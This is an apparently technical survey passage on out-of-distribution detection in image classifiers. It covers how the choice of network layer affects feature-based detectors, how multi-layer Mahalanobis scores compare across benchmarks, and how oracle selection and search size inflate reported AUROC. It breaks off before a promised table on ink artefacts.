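When the configurations are only a sample from a larger space, the curves are uncertain, especially towards the right, where they depend on a few of the best results. Researchers usually estimate this uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the results, but this can fail badly. Tang and colleagues simulated searches with 50 results and found that, at a budget of 20 trials, the 95% intervals contained the true value only about 70% of the time. *Show Your Work with Confidence* (2023) provides confidence bands that contain the entire true curve as often as they are meant to, along with software to compute them. It also finds advantages in plotting the median instead of the mean.

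*Hyperparameter Loss Surfaces Are Simple Near their Optima* (2025) likewise treats random search as a simple standard for comparing how hard different models are to tune. Researchers who compare OOD detectors could adopt these curves with little extra work, since they only have to record the score of every configuration they already try.

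## Choosing the network layer for feature-based detectors

For a detector such as Mahalanobis distance, the network layer is usually the setting with the most options. A percentile or temperature setting changes how the detector processes a given set of activations, while the layer setting changes which activations it receives. Activations from different layers may carry information about different kinds of OOD data, so the rule for choosing layers can determine whether feature-based detectors beat confidence-based ones.

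### Computing a score at any layer

A convolutional layer produces a grid of activations for each of its channels. Anthony and Kamnitsas (2023), in *On the use of Mahalanobis distance for out-of-distribution detection with neural networks*, turned these grids into a score at every layer of a network. The procedure has four steps:

1. Run the training images through the network and record the activations $h$ at layer $\ell$, which has $M$ channels and a grid of $D \times D$ positions.
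2. Average each channel over all positions. This step, called pooling, gives each image a vector $z$ of $M$ numbers:

$$z_m = \frac{1}{D^2}\sum_{u=1}^{D}\sum_{v=1}^{D} h_{uvm}.$$

3. Compute the mean of these vectors for each class, and their covariance.
4. Record and pool the activations of a new image in the same way, and compute its Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class mean.

For k-nearest neighbours, step 3 stores the vectors and step 4 finds the distance to the $k$-th closest one.

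Pooling keeps the calculation manageable. For a 224-pixel image, the first stage of a ResNet-18 outputs 64 channels of 56 × 56 positions, or 200,704 activations. Their covariance matrix would have about 40 billion entries and take up 161 gigabytes. Pooling each channel to a single value reduces the matrix to 64 × 64 entries.

Averaging each channel over all positions nearly erases the signal from small objects. If an ink mark covers 1% of the positions and raises a channel by 5 units there, the channel's average rises by only 0.05. That rise is detectable only if the average hardly varies between training images.

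Step 3 can also fail on small datasets. Anthony and Kamnitsas estimated a separate covariance matrix for each class, while Lee and colleagues used one for all classes. The Alzheimer's class in OpenMIBOOD's brain-scan benchmark has 197 training scans. At a layer with 512 features, a separate covariance matrix for that class would have no inverse, because 197 points vary along at most 196 directions. A shared matrix avoids the problem in this benchmark.

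A comparison should name the exact operation as well as the block, because "layer" can mean several things. Anthony and Kamnitsas recorded activations after every operation, including convolutions, batch normalisations and ReLUs, which set negative values to zero. AUROC was generally higher after a ReLU than after the two operations before it. One possible reason is that positive and negative activations cancel out when averaged. For example, activations of 2 and −2 average to 0 before the ReLU and to 1 after it.

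A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and represents each patch as a vector called a token. A ViT-B/32 has 49 patch tokens for a 224-pixel image, plus a class token from which the classifier makes its prediction. The detector can use either the class token or the average of the patch tokens. Before the first block, the class token is the same for every image, so a detector can't use it to tell images apart, but the average of the patch tokens already contains image information.

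The other choice is whether to take the token before or after layer normalisation, which subtracts the token's mean and divides by its standard deviation. For example, the tokens (1, 3) and (10, 30) both become (−1, 1). A detector that relies on unusually large activations could tell them apart before this step but not after it. Because of options like these, Anthony and colleagues were able to try 139 places in a ViT-B/32, which has only 12 blocks.

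### What early and late layers respond to

Early layers respond to edges, colours and simple textures, while later ones respond to object parts and classes. A new scanner changes the edges and colours in an image, so the change tends to be detectable in early layers. An unfamiliar animal has much the same edges and colours as a familiar one, so it may be detectable only in later layers.

Guglielmo and Masana (2025), in *Leveraging Intermediate Representations for Better Out-of-Distribution Detection*, computed the energy score from the activations of each layer of a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, instead of from the logits. The first layers were good at detecting blurred, noisy or otherwise corrupted CIFAR-10 images. The best layers for detecting images of new classes tended to be near the end of the network.

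Not every change in appearance is easy to detect in early layers. In OpenMIBOOD's surgical videos, the multi-layer version of Mahalanobis distance had an average AUROC of only 65.05% on frames with smoke. Gutbrod and colleagues point out that the smoke is often faint and away from the instruments. They suspect that the network barely encodes the rest of the picture because it was trained to classify instruments.

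Even when a layer encodes a change, the detector can give it little weight. In an early block of a ResNet-18 trained on skin photographs, Anthony and colleagues found that the training images tended to vary a lot along the directions most sensitive to ink colour. Mahalanobis distance divides by that variation, so even a large change of colour may add little to the score. When they removed the five most colour-sensitive directions, the gap in AUROC between ink colours shrank.

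### The search for a single best layer

Early results suggested that one layer might be enough. In *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs in Deep Neural Networks Using an Early-Layer Output* (2019), Abdelzad, Czarnecki and colleagues fitted a one-class support vector machine at each layer to learn a boundary around the ID data. They kept the layer with the lowest detection error on one OOD dataset. In a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, layer 13 was best whether that dataset was Tiny ImageNet, LSUN, iSUN or SVHN. They concluded that the choice of OOD dataset hardly affects which layer is best.

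Four datasets are a weak basis for that conclusion, especially as three of them consist of photographs that researchers shrink to CIFAR's size. *Layer Adaptive Deep Neural Networks for Out-of-distribution Detection* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) reports that earlier studies, including the 2019 one, often shrank images with linear interpolation, which leaves jagged artefacts that make them easy to detect. If the three datasets share these artefacts, the same early layer may well suit all of them. The artefacts can't explain the result on SVHN, whose images are already the right size, but its house numbers also look very different from CIFAR-10's photographs.

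Wang and colleagues shrank their images with a method that leaves fewer artefacts. They used iSUN to choose a layer for the 2019 detector, then tested the detector on five other datasets. They compared it with their own method, which puts a detector at many layers and uses the highest score. The table gives AUROC for a VGG-16 trained on CIFAR-100.

| OOD test set | Maximum softmax probability | One layer, chosen on iSUN | Highest score over layers |
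|---|---|---|---|
| LSUN (scenes) | 73.00% | 75.10% | 72.48% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 77.10% | 79.84% | 80.57% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 75.43% | 78.43% | 87.07% |
| Textures | 75.75% | 77.76% | 93.28% |
| Plain colours | 62.66% | 58.10% | 96.71% |

The layer chosen on iSUN, a set of scenes, did well on LSUN, which also contains scenes. But it did worse than maximum softmax probability on plain colours, where the multi-layer method was almost perfect. Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned the network, which may explain part of that method's advantage. Choosing the layer on similar images did not always work either. On a ResNet-34 trained on CIFAR-100, the layer chosen on iSUN reached only 51.91% on LSUN, against 75.63% for maximum softmax probability.

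Anthony and Kamnitsas tested how the choice of layer affects Mahalanobis distance on chest X-rays. They trained a ResNet-18 to tell enlarged hearts from collapsed lungs, then added either a grey square or a white ring to the test images. Squares were easier to detect at earlier layers, while detection of rings peaked at a different depth. Fitting a weight for each layer to suit one artefact made detection of the other worse.

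They then tested real differences between patients. In a ResNet-18 trained on X-rays without medical devices, pacemakers were easiest to detect after the network's 51st operation. In another trained only on X-rays of men, X-rays of women were easiest to detect after the 44th. These peaks are fairly close together, so the real examples show a smaller difference than the artificial ones. Anthony and colleagues later cited the 2023 paper for a stronger claim, that the best layer for one artefact can be the least effective for another.

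### How the layer can change a conclusion

In one of the clearest published examples of this problem, Anthony and colleagues trained ResNet-18 classifiers on skin photographs with 25 random seeds and measured how well Mahalanobis distance detected red, purple and black ink. They plotted the average AUROC for each colour at every layer except those that only shrink the feature maps.

Red ink was easier to detect than purple or black at most layers. This fits Anthony and colleagues' main finding that detectors do better on artefacts that resemble what the classifier looks for, here reddish skin lesions. But at some layers red ink was no easier to detect than the other colours, and the paper highlights one layer with the effect and one without it. Researchers who used only the second layer would have concluded that ink colour doesn't matter. The paper describes this as a reversal of the trend,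 although in its example red ink loses its advantage without another colour becoming easier to detect.

The curves for red are uncertain even with 25 seeds, because the dataset has only 22 images with red ink alone, compared with 1,481 for purple and 839 for black. More seeds reduce the error from training but not the error from having so few images. At an AUROC of $A$, $n$ OOD images contribute a standard error of at most $\sqrt{A(1-A)/n}$, which is 8.5 points for 22 images at an AUROC of 80%. All the layers use the same 22 images, so comparing layers is more reliable than comparing colours. The wider study also tested hundreds of coloured charts, so its main finding doesn't depend on these 22 images.

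### Why multi-layer Mahalanobis distance both fails and wins

If different layers detect different things, combining them seems the obvious solution. The multi-layer detector of Lee and colleagues does this with a weighted sum of Mahalanobis distances,

$$S(x) = \sum_\ell \alpha_\ell\, S_\ell(x),$$

with the weights $\alpha_\ell$ fitted by logistic regression on ID and OOD images. The table compares it with Mahalanobis distance at the penultimate layer alone, using near-OOD AUROC from Zhang and colleagues for the first four rows and from Gutbrod and colleagues for the other three.

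| Benchmark | Penultimate layer | Multi-layer |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 84.20% | 60.43% |
| CIFAR-100 | 58.69% | 46.31% |
| ImageNet-200 | 61.93% | 54.32% |
| ImageNet-1K | 55.44% | 49.67% |
| Tumour cells | 63.21% | 91.84% |
| Surgical videos | 76.48% | 97.11% |
| Brain scans | 96.15% | 99.46% |

Adding layers made the detector worse on all four OpenOOD benchmarks, and on ImageNet-1K it did no better than chance. On the medical data, adding layers improved the detector every time, giving an average score of 96.14%.

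Gutbrod and colleagues warn that the medical result may be misleading because the detector behind it uses early layers, where differences in appearance are most visible. It is the only one of their 24 detectors that uses these layers. Their tumour-cell benchmark comes close to separating differences in appearance from differences in content, because some of its image groups differ from the training data mainly in the scanner and others mainly in the type of tumour.

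| What differs from the training data | Group | Penultimate layer | Multi-layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly the scanner | 1b | 56.89% | 98.56% |
| Mainly the scanner | 1c | 60.31% | 99.82% |
| Mainly the tumour type | 5 | 63.67% | 71.50% |
| Mainly the tumour type | 7 | 52.45% | 73.78% |
| Tumour type and appearance | average of five groups | 65.27% | 99.52% |

The multi-layer detector was almost perfect at recognising images from a new scanner, even when the tumours were of the same type. It was far weaker on groups 5 and 7, which contain new tumour types from the familiar scanner. At a threshold that accepts 95% of the ID images, it missed 84% of group 5 and 87% of group 7. The other five of the benchmark's seven near-OOD groups also differ in appearance, which raises the average to 91.84%. The average over groups 5 and 7 alone would be 72.64%.

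That is still higher than any of the other 23 detectors scored on either group, so recognising scanners doesn't fully explain the method's lead. But its weights were fitted on OOD validation images that included both groups, which gave it an advantage over detectors with nothing to fit.

In OpenOOD, by contrast, Zhang and colleagues made sure that each near-OOD group includes a dataset from the same source as the ID data, to keep differences in appearance small. Both CIFAR datasets, for example, are subsets of the same larger collection. Early layers have little to detect in such cases.

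Fitted weights can turn this into a loss. Suppose, for example, that a detector combines an early-layer score with a late-layer score. For ID images, the two scores are independent and normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A new scanner raises the early score by 3 and the late score by 0.5. A new tumour type does not change the early score but raises the late score by 1. Logistic regression on images from the new scanner would weight the early score six times as heavily as the late score.

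| OOD data | Late layer alone | Weights fitted on the new scanner |
|---|---|---|
| New scanner | 64% | 98% |
| New tumour type | 76% | 55% |

With these weights, the early layer mostly adds noise when the scanner is familiar. The combined detector then does much worse than the late layer alone, even though the weights were optimal for the validation data.

The validation data also helped the method more in OpenMIBOOD, where they come from the same sources as the near-OOD test sets, than on OpenOOD's ImageNet benchmarks, where they don't. This probably contributes to the reversal but doesn't fully explain it, because the method did at least as well on the medical far-OOD datasets, which weren't used for tuning.

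The method also misses some obvious changes in appearance. In Guglielmo and Masana's CIFAR-10 results, its AUROC was 99.17% on handwritten digits but only 52.47% on textures. Neither OpenOOD nor OpenMIBOOD reports the method with different weights on the same test data, which would show how much of its performance is due to the layers and how much to the fitting. Researchers could find out by fitting the weights on one near-OOD dataset and testing on the others. They could also include a simple detector based on pixel intensities. If it does almost as well as the early layers, the test mostly measures differences in how the images were made.

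### Confidence scores at intermediate layers

Two studies from 2025 applied confidence-based scores to intermediate layers and reached different conclusions. In Guglielmo and Masana's ResNet-18, some hidden layers consistently beat the output layer. The table gives the average AUROC over three training runs on CIFAR-10. The second row uses oracle selection. The last three rows apply a standard detector to a feature vector made up of the energies of all the layers.

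| Score | Near-OOD | Far-OOD |
|---|---|---|
| Energy at the output | 87.58% | 91.21% |
| Energy at the best hidden layer (oracle) | 90.25% | 96.00% |
| All layers, k-nearest neighbours | 85.09% | 88.98% |
| All layers, reconstruction error | 81.77% | 86.24% |
| All layers, Mahalanobis distance | 66.53% | 87.59% |

The hidden layers contain useful information, but none of the three practical combinations beat the output, so a user who didn't know which layer to pick would have done better using the output alone.

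*Mysteries of the Deep* (Meza De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo et al., 2025) studied large pretrained models with ImageNet-1K as the ID data. Several were vision-language models such as CLIP, which can classify an image without further training by comparing it with descriptions like "a photo of a dog". For most models, the final layer gave the best results. Using a single intermediate layer instead brought small and inconsistent improvements, if any.

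Some of this may be because they scored each intermediate layer with the classification or projection head that the model had learned for its final layer. An early layer can therefore do badly even if its activations contain useful information, because the head doesn't suit them. Mahalanobis distance doesn't have this problem, because it computes new means and a new covariance at each layer. Guglielmo and Masana didn't reuse a head either, and they had the benefit of an oracle, a smaller network and simpler images. The two studies therefore don't contradict each other, and neither shows how Mahalanobis distance would do at the intermediate layers of CLIP.

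Meza De la Jara and colleagues got the largest gains from averaging the scores of three to six well-chosen layers, mainly in CLIP models. Ordinary supervised transformers hardly improved, and in some larger models, adding too many layers made detection worse. The best combinations were similar across OOD datasets but changed with the ID dataset.

### Fixing the direction of the score

Guglielmo and Masana found that the energy score, which should be higher for OOD images, was lower for these images at some of the best hidden layers. They reported the results with whichever direction was correct.

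Choosing the direction of each layer's score after seeing the test results is reasonable in a study of what information the layers contain, but unfair in a comparison of detectors. Reversing a score turns an AUROC of 30% into 70%, so no layer can score below 50% if researchers choose the direction this way. A detector with 66 possible layers then effectively has 132 configurations.

Choosing the direction separately for each dataset increases the advantage. Suppose a layer has an AUROC of 30% on near-OOD data and 70% on far-OOD data. Reversing the direction for the near-OOD data gives 70% on both. But a deployed detector has to use one direction for all inputs, so its average AUROC is 50% whichever direction it uses.

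OOD images can also be closer to a class mean than ID images are. With 512 independent, normally distributed features, the squared Mahalanobis distance of ID images from their class mean averages 512. An OOD image whose features all equal the class mean has a distance of 0, so it looks more typical than any training image. Very plain images might have features close to the class mean at some layers.

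The simplest rule is to fix the direction in the detector's definition, so that a larger distance always means "more OOD". If researchers want to allow reversal, they should treat the direction as a setting, choose it on validation data and use the same direction for every test set. An AUROC well below 50% is then a failure, and the paper should report it as one.

### Comparing the policies

A benchmark can use the penultimate layer every time, choose one layer on validation data, use a fixed relative depth, or combine several layers. Anthony and Kamnitsas tried versions of most of these policies on the same networks, so we can see how much the policy matters. The table gives the average AUROC over five splits of the data. ODIN's settings were tuned on OOD data, and the sums across layers give each layer the same weight.

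| Detector and layer policy | Pacemakers, ResNet-18 | Women, ResNet-18 | Pacemakers, VGG-16 | Women, VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 58.4% | 57.0% | 58.3% | 56.6% |
| ODIN | 66.1% | 60.4% | 70.3% | 64.4% |
| Mahalanobis, penultimate layer | 57.1% | 55.6% | 55.8% | 55.2% |
| Mahalanobis, sum of layers | 64.5% | 64.3% | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Mahalanobis, sum without the penultimate layer | 71.4% | 70.3% | 67.4% | 66.7% |
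| Mahalanobis, best layer (oracle) | 75.1% | 72.2% | 76.4% | 76.3% |

Mahalanobis distance performs worse than maximum softmax probability in all four columns when computed at the penultimate layer, but outperforms it by 9 to 13 points in all four when computed with the sum that excludes that layer. This change also moves it from behind ODIN to ahead of it in three columns.

**Always using the penultimate layer** requires no extra work and no OOD data. It also gives most detectors the same activations, so differences in the results reflect the scoring rules. It suits confidence-based detectors and detectors designed for that layer, such as the original version of k-nearest neighbours, but it puts Mahalanobis distance at a disadvantage when the OOD data differ mainly in appearance. This policy makes the most sense if the users of the comparison will have access only to the penultimate layer.

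Choosing one layer on validation data gives feature-based detectors a better chance, but they will tend to do well on OOD data similar to the validation data. Suppose layer A has an AUROC of 90% on new scanners and 55% on new classes, while layer B has 75% on both. If the validation data contain only new scanners, A scores higher. If they contain both in equal numbers, B scores higher, with an average of 75% against 72.5%. If the test includes both kinds of OOD data, the validation data should too. The detector should then use the chosen layer for every test set.

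Searching every layer takes far more storage for k-nearest neighbours than for Mahalanobis distance. Mahalanobis distance uses class means and covariance matrices, which can be collected at all layers in one pass through the training data. For a ViT-B/32 with 139 places to choose from, 768 features at each and 1,000 classes, these take up less than a gigabyte. K-nearest neighbours has to store the feature vectors themselves, which take up about 547 gigabytes for ImageNet's 1.28 million training images. Researchers could save space by searching fewer layers for k-nearest neighbours, but they should then search the same layers for Mahalanobis distance.

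It is easy to overlook when a comparison tries more layers for one detector than for another. Anthony and colleagues tried Mahalanobis distance at 66 layers of a ResNet-18 but Neural Activation Coverage, another feature-based detector, at only one. Neural Activation Coverage did poorly on every task, and we can't tell from their results whether the method or the layer caused this.

Using a fixed relative depth, such as three quarters of the way through the network, avoids a search on the benchmark itself, but evidence suggests that the best depth varies between networks. Abdelzad and colleagues found that the best layer changed when they trained the same architecture on CIFAR-100 instead of CIFAR-10. Anthony and Kamnitsas divided their ResNet-18 and VGG-16 networks into four parts and found that pacemakers were easiest to detect in the last part of both architectures. X-rays of women were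 easiest to detect in the third part of the ResNet-18 but in the last part of the VGG-16. A fixed depth favours detectors that happen to work well there, so researchers should at least choose it using data outside the comparison.

**Combining layers** avoids having to pick one, but requires deciding how much each should count. If the features are normally distributed, the squared Mahalanobis distance at a layer with $d$ features has a mean of $d$ and a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2d}$. For layers with 64 and 512 features, the standard deviations are 11.3 and 32, so in a plain sum the 512-feature layer has almost three times as much influence on the ranking of ordinary images.

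*Out-of-distribution Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024), a survey, describes a method that divides each distance by the number of channels to stop deep layers from dominating. In this example, that overcorrects, because the standard deviations become 0.18 and 0.06, giving the early layer almost three times as much influence as the deep one. Subtracting each layer's mean score on the training data and dividing by its standard deviation gives both layers equal influence on ID images. Anthony and Kamnitsas did this in their own method, which adds the standardised distances within each of the four parts of the network.

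That method produces four scores and flags an image if any of them exceeds its threshold. On the pacemaker and women tasks together, it had a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on ID and OOD images) of 71.40%, compared with 68.14% for a single sum with optimised weights. Anthony and Kamnitsas describe this as an upper bound because they chose the thresholds using the same two tasks.

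Using several thresholds also raises the number of false alarms. If each of four independent detectors rejects 5% of ID images, together they reject $1-0.95^4$, or 18.5%. To keep the total at 5%, each may reject only about 1.3%. Detectors on real layers are not independent, so researchers should set the thresholds by measuring the combined false alarms on ID data.

It is also possible to choose a combination without OOD data. Meza De la Jara and colleagues sort the scores of unlabelled ID images into a histogram and pick the combination whose histogram has the lowest entropy,

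$$H = -\sum_b p_b \log p_b,$$

where $p_b$ is the share of images in bin $b$. The idea is that tightly clustered ID scores leave more room to separate OOD images. With a CLIP ViT-B/32, this raised the average AUROC over four OOD datasets from 89.87% to 93.42%. With a ViT-B/16, the average FPR95 fell from 42.27% to 30.70%, but on the SUN dataset it rose from 37.41% to 45.58%.

Low entropy doesn't always mean good detection. Suppose the final layer's scores are spread evenly over eight bins, so their entropy is $H = \log 8$. Averaging them with a layer that gives every image the same score halves their range. If the bins keep their width, the scores now fill four bins and $H$ drops to $\log 4$, but the order of the images and the AUROC stay the same. Choosing the lowest entropy would therefore select the combination that includes the useless layer. This criterion needs testing on each type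 of model before it is used in a benchmark.

For a general comparison, it is most informative to report each feature-based detector twice, once at the penultimate layer and once at a layer chosen on the shared validation data. If it beats a confidence-based detector both times, the result doesn't depend on the layer policy. If it wins only at the chosen layer, readers need to know that its advantage depends on having suitable validation data. Combinations with fitted weights are best listed separately because they learn more from the OOD examples than the other detectors. A plot of AUROC at every layer, with a separate curve for each OOD dataset, takes little extra work once the layer scores have been computed and lets readers check whether a different layer would have changed the conclusion.

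## What goes wrong when only the best configuration is reported

A search over layers and settings can produce hundreds of results for one detector, and many papers report only the highest. If researchers find that result by looking at the test data, which is called oracle selection, it overstates the performance a user would get. A test set has a limited number of images, so some configurations score above their true level by chance, and the top result probably comes from one of them. Researchers who pick the best layer for each OOD dataset also use information about the test that nobody has when a detector is deployed.

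More test images reduce the gain from luck but not the gain from knowledge. Both gains tend to grow with the number of configurations tried. Maximum softmax probability has only one configuration, so it benefits from neither.

### How far off a single AUROC can be

In 1982, James Hanley and Barbara McNeil published a formula for the standard error of an AUROC. For an AUROC of $A$ measured on $n_O$ OOD images and $n_I$ ID images, it is

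$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{A(1-A) + (n_O-1)(Q_1-A^2) + (n_I-1)(Q_2-A^2)}{n_O\, n_I}},$$

$$Q_1 = \frac{A}{2-A}, \qquad Q_2 = \frac{2A^2}{1+A}.$$

$Q_1$ is the probability that two random OOD images both score higher than one random ID image, and $Q_2$ is the probability that one random OOD image scores higher than both of two random ID images. The formulas for both assume a particular shape for the score distributions, so the result is approximate.

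The skin photographs of Anthony and colleagues include 22 with only red ink, which they compared with 6,316 ID images. At an AUROC of 0.8, $Q_1$ is 0.667 and $Q_2$ is 0.711, so the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.16 + 21 \times 0.0267 + 6315 \times 0.0711}{22 \times 6316}} = 0.057,$$

or 5.7 percentage points. That is less than the worst case of 8.5 points for 22 images, but still large. Collecting more ID images would hardly help, because nearly all of the error comes from the 22 OOD images. The table applies the formula to other groups in the same study. The colour charts are coloured patches that appear in some of the photographs.

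| OOD images | Number | Standard error at an AUROC of 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Black colour charts | 5 | 11.9 points |
| Red ink | 22 | 5.7 points |
| Red colour charts | 321 | 1.5 points |
| Black ink | 839 | 0.9 points |
| Purple ink | 1,481 | 0.7 points |

Training more networks doesn't solve the problem if they all face the same images. Suppose the choice of images contributes an error of 5.7 points that all networks share, and the random seed contributes a separate error of 2.5 points for each network. The standard error of an average over $R$ seeds is then

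$$\sqrt{5.7^2 + \frac{2.5^2}{R}}.$$

This is 6.2 points for one seed and 5.7 for 25 seeds. Averaging over seeds reduces the error from the images only to the extent that the difficult images differ between networks.

Confidence intervals over seeds can look far too precise. For Mahalanobis distance on a VGG-16, Anthony and colleagues report an AUROC of 80.02% on red ink, with a 95% interval of about one point either way. That interval measures how much the average would vary with other training runs. An interval for other photographs with red ink would extend about 11 points either way.

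### The expected best of many noisy results

Suppose a detector has $N$ configurations that are all equally good, with a true AUROC of $\mu$. The measured AUROC of configuration $i$ is $\mu + \sigma Z_i$, where $\sigma$ is the standard error and $Z_i$ is a standard normal error. If $M$ is the largest of the $N$ errors, the expected best result is $\mu + \sigma E[M]$. For any $t > 0$,

$$e^{tE[M]} \le E[e^{tM}] \le \sum_{i=1}^{N} E[e^{tZ_i}] = N e^{t^2/2}.$$

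The first step is Jensen's inequality. The second holds because the largest of several positive numbers is at most their sum, and the third uses the known average of $e^{tZ}$ for a standard normal $Z$. Taking logarithms and dividing by $t$ gives

$$E[M] \le \frac{\ln N}{t} + \frac{t}{2}.$$

The right-hand side is smallest at $t = \sqrt{2\ln N}$, where it equals $\sqrt{2 \ln N}$. The best result therefore overstates the true AUROC by at most $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln N}$ on average. If the errors are independent, the average overstatement approaches this bound as $N$ grows. The next table gives the bound and the average overstatement for the configurations that Anthony and colleagues tried.

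| Detector and network | $N$ | Expected gain, independent errors | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| ReAct | 4 | 1.0$\sigma$ | 1.7$\sigma$ |
| Mahalanobis distance, ResNet-18 | 66 | 2.4$\sigma$ | 2.9$\sigma$ |
| Mahalanobis distance, ViT-B/32 | 139 | 2.6$\sigma$ | 3.1$\sigma$ |
| K-nearest neighbours, ResNet-18 | 330 | 2.9$\sigma$ | 3.4$\sigma$ |
| K-nearest neighbours, ViT-B/32 | 695 | 3.1$\sigma$ | 3.6$\sigma$ |

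The gain from luck rises quickly over the first few configurations and then slowly. Going from one configuration to four adds one standard error, while going from 66 to 330 adds half of one. Luck therefore distorts comparisons most when one detector has nothing to tune and the other has a few dozen configurations or more.

In practice the errors are far from independent, because every configuration faces the same images and neighbouring layers order them similarly. If any two errors have a correlation of $\rho$, we can write each as a shared part and a separate part:

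$$Z_i = \sqrt{\rho}\,U + \sqrt{1-\rho}\,V_i.$$

The shared part $U$ raises or lowers all the results together and averages zero, so it adds nothing to the expected gain from choosing the best one. If the results have correlation $\rho$, the expected gain is multiplied by $\sqrt{1-\rho}$. At a correlation of 0.9, the gain for 330 configurations falls from 2.9 standard errors to 0.9.

Real differences between configurations further shrink the gain from luck. A layer whose true AUROC is ten points below the best needs a very large error to rank first, so only configurations near the top have a realistic chance. The values in the table are closer to an upper limit than to typical gains. The expected-best curves used to compare search budgets don't remove the gain from luck, because they are calculated from the observed scores.

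### Luck can also lead to a worse choice

Noise can make researchers choose a worse configuration as well as overstate its performance. Cawley and Talbot (2010) showed this in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, using artificial data for which they could calculate each classifier's true error. They drew 1,000 datasets of 64 points each. For each dataset, they adjusted a classifier's settings step by step to lower its cross-validation error, which is the average error when each part of the data in turn is held out from training.

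The average cross-validation error fell throughout the search. The true error fell at first, but after 30 to 40 steps it began to rise slowly. By then the search was fitting the settings to accidental features of the 64 points.

Researchers who choose an OOD detector's layer on a small validation set may miss a better layer. Their test result is still an unbiased estimate of the chosen layer's performance, as long as they didn't use the test data to choose it. Oracle selection picks the layer that scores best on the test set, but this inflates the reported result.

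Cawley and Talbot also distinguish two kinds of error in the measure used to select a configuration. A constant bias does not affect the choice. For example, if easy validation OOD data raise every configuration's AUROC by five points, the ranking stays the same. Random errors that differ between configurations can change the ranking, so a small validation set can be worse than a larger one that is too easy.

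In their experiments on ordinary classifiers, these effects were often as large as the differences between learning algorithms. They conclude that researchers should compare combinations of an algorithm and a selection procedure, and repeat the selection every time they fit a model to new data. For OOD detectors, this means comparing candidates such as "Mahalanobis distance with the layer chosen on 1,000 validation images" rather than just "Mahalanobis distance".

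### Choosing a different layer for each test set

Knowing which configuration works best on each OOD set raises the reported score even when the test sets are so large that luck plays no part. Suppose detector A has only one configuration, with an AUROC of 80% on each of two OOD sets. Detector B can use many layers. One layer beats A on the first set and another beats A on the second, so B looks better if we report its best layer for each set, even though its other layers average below 75%.

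| Detector and layer | OOD set 1 | OOD set 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| B, layer 1 | 90% | 60% | 75% |
| B, layer 2 | 60% | 90% | 75% |
| B, best layer for each set | 90% | 90% | 90% |

If researchers choose a separate layer for each dataset, B scores 90 and the other method scores 80. If they use the same layer for every dataset, B scores at most 75, below the other method's 80. A deployed detector can't switch between the two layers, just as it can't switch between ODIN's separate settings for each dataset.

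If $A_{cs}$ is the AUROC of configuration $c$ on OOD set $s$, and there are $S$ sets, the gain from choosing separately is

$$\frac{1}{S}\sum_{s} \max_c A_{cs} \;-\; \max_c \frac{1}{S}\sum_s A_{cs}.$$

For B this is $90 - 75 = 15$ points. It is never negative, and it is zero for a detector that has only one configuration or whose best configuration is the same on every set. Splitting the same test data into smaller groups can increase it but never reduce it, because each new group can keep the configuration of the group it came from. A paper that chooses a layer for each of ten datasets can therefore give its tunable detectors a larger advantage than one that chooses one layer for near-OOD and another for far-OOD.

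Users sometimes know partly what OOD inputs to expect. Suppose a user expects a share $q$ of them to resemble set 1 and the rest to resemble set 2. Both sets are compared with the same ID data, so the AUROC of layer 1 on the mixture is $60 + 30q$. That exceeds A's 80% when $q$ is above two thirds. A hospital that expects most of its unusual scans to come from one known scanner could reasonably choose B with layer 1.

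At the other extreme, the user may have examples from only one set when choosing the layer, and then encounter the other set. A user who chooses on set 1 picks layer 1, which scores 60% on set 2, and a user who chooses on set 2 picks layer 2, which scores 60% on set 1, so the average is 60%. B's AUROC is therefore 90%, 75% or 60%, depending on the selection rule, while A's remains 80%.

Researchers can measure the two gains separately with scores they already have. They split the ID images and each OOD set at random into two halves and compute three averages over the OOD sets:

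1. Choose the best configuration for each set on the first half, and take its AUROC on the first half.
2. Keep those configurations, and take their AUROC on the second half.
3. Choose the single configuration with the best average on the first half, and take its AUROC on the second half.

The difference between the first two averages estimates the gain from luck, and the difference between the last two estimates the gain from knowledge. For example, if the averages are 91%, 90% and 75%, luck adds one point and knowledge adds 15. Early papers such as those on ODIN tuned on held-out images from each test dataset, which removed the gain from luck but not the gain from knowledge.

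### A study of 40 methods with oracle selection

In a study submitted in February 2026 and later presented at the computer-vision conference CVPR, Anthony and colleagues used coloured artefacts to investigate whether detectors find an unfamiliar object more easily when it looks like the region a classifier attends to. They call this the "Invisible Gorilla Effect", after an experiment in which people counting basketball passes between players in white shirts often failed to notice a person in a black gorilla suit.

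The study covers 40 methods: 17 feature-based and 13 confidence-based post-hoc detectors, five methods that change how the classifier is trained, and five that use a separate model. Anthony and colleagues ran them on seven benchmarks made from three public datasets of skin photographs, chest X-rays and industrial parts. They trained ResNet-18, VGG-16 and ViT-B/32 classifiers with 25 random seeds on images without the relevant artefacts.

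They classified each artefact as similar or dissimilar by the distance between its average colour and that of the region that matters for the task. Skin lesions are reddish brown on average, so red ink counts as similar, while green, purple and black ink count as dissimilar. The cut-off distance differed between benchmarks.

They report trying 3,795 configurations. The supplement's settings tables give the following counts.

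| Group | ResNet-18 | VGG-16 | ViT-B/32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 feature-based detectors | 1,423 | 914 | 2,961 |
| 13 confidence-based detectors | 514 | 446 | 686 |
| 5 methods with a separate model | 75 | 51 | 148 |
| 5 methods that change training | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Total | 2,017 | 1,416 | 3,800 |

The reported total matches the ViT-B/32 column without the five methods that change training, which have one configuration each. It therefore covers only one of the three networks. The main results use ResNet-18, which had about 2,000 configurations.

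The number of these configurations varies widely between detectors. On VGG-16, Mahalanobis distance has 42 and k-nearest neighbours has 210, both fewer than on the other two networks, while maximum softmax probability has one. The confidence-based detectors also differ from each other. On ResNet-18, WeiPer has 324 configurations, GradNorm has 132, and the other eleven have 58 in total.

Anthony and colleagues used oracle selection separately for each artefact type, averaging over the 25 seeds. The results for red ink and for the other colours can therefore come from different layers. The next table gives AUROC on photographs with ink.

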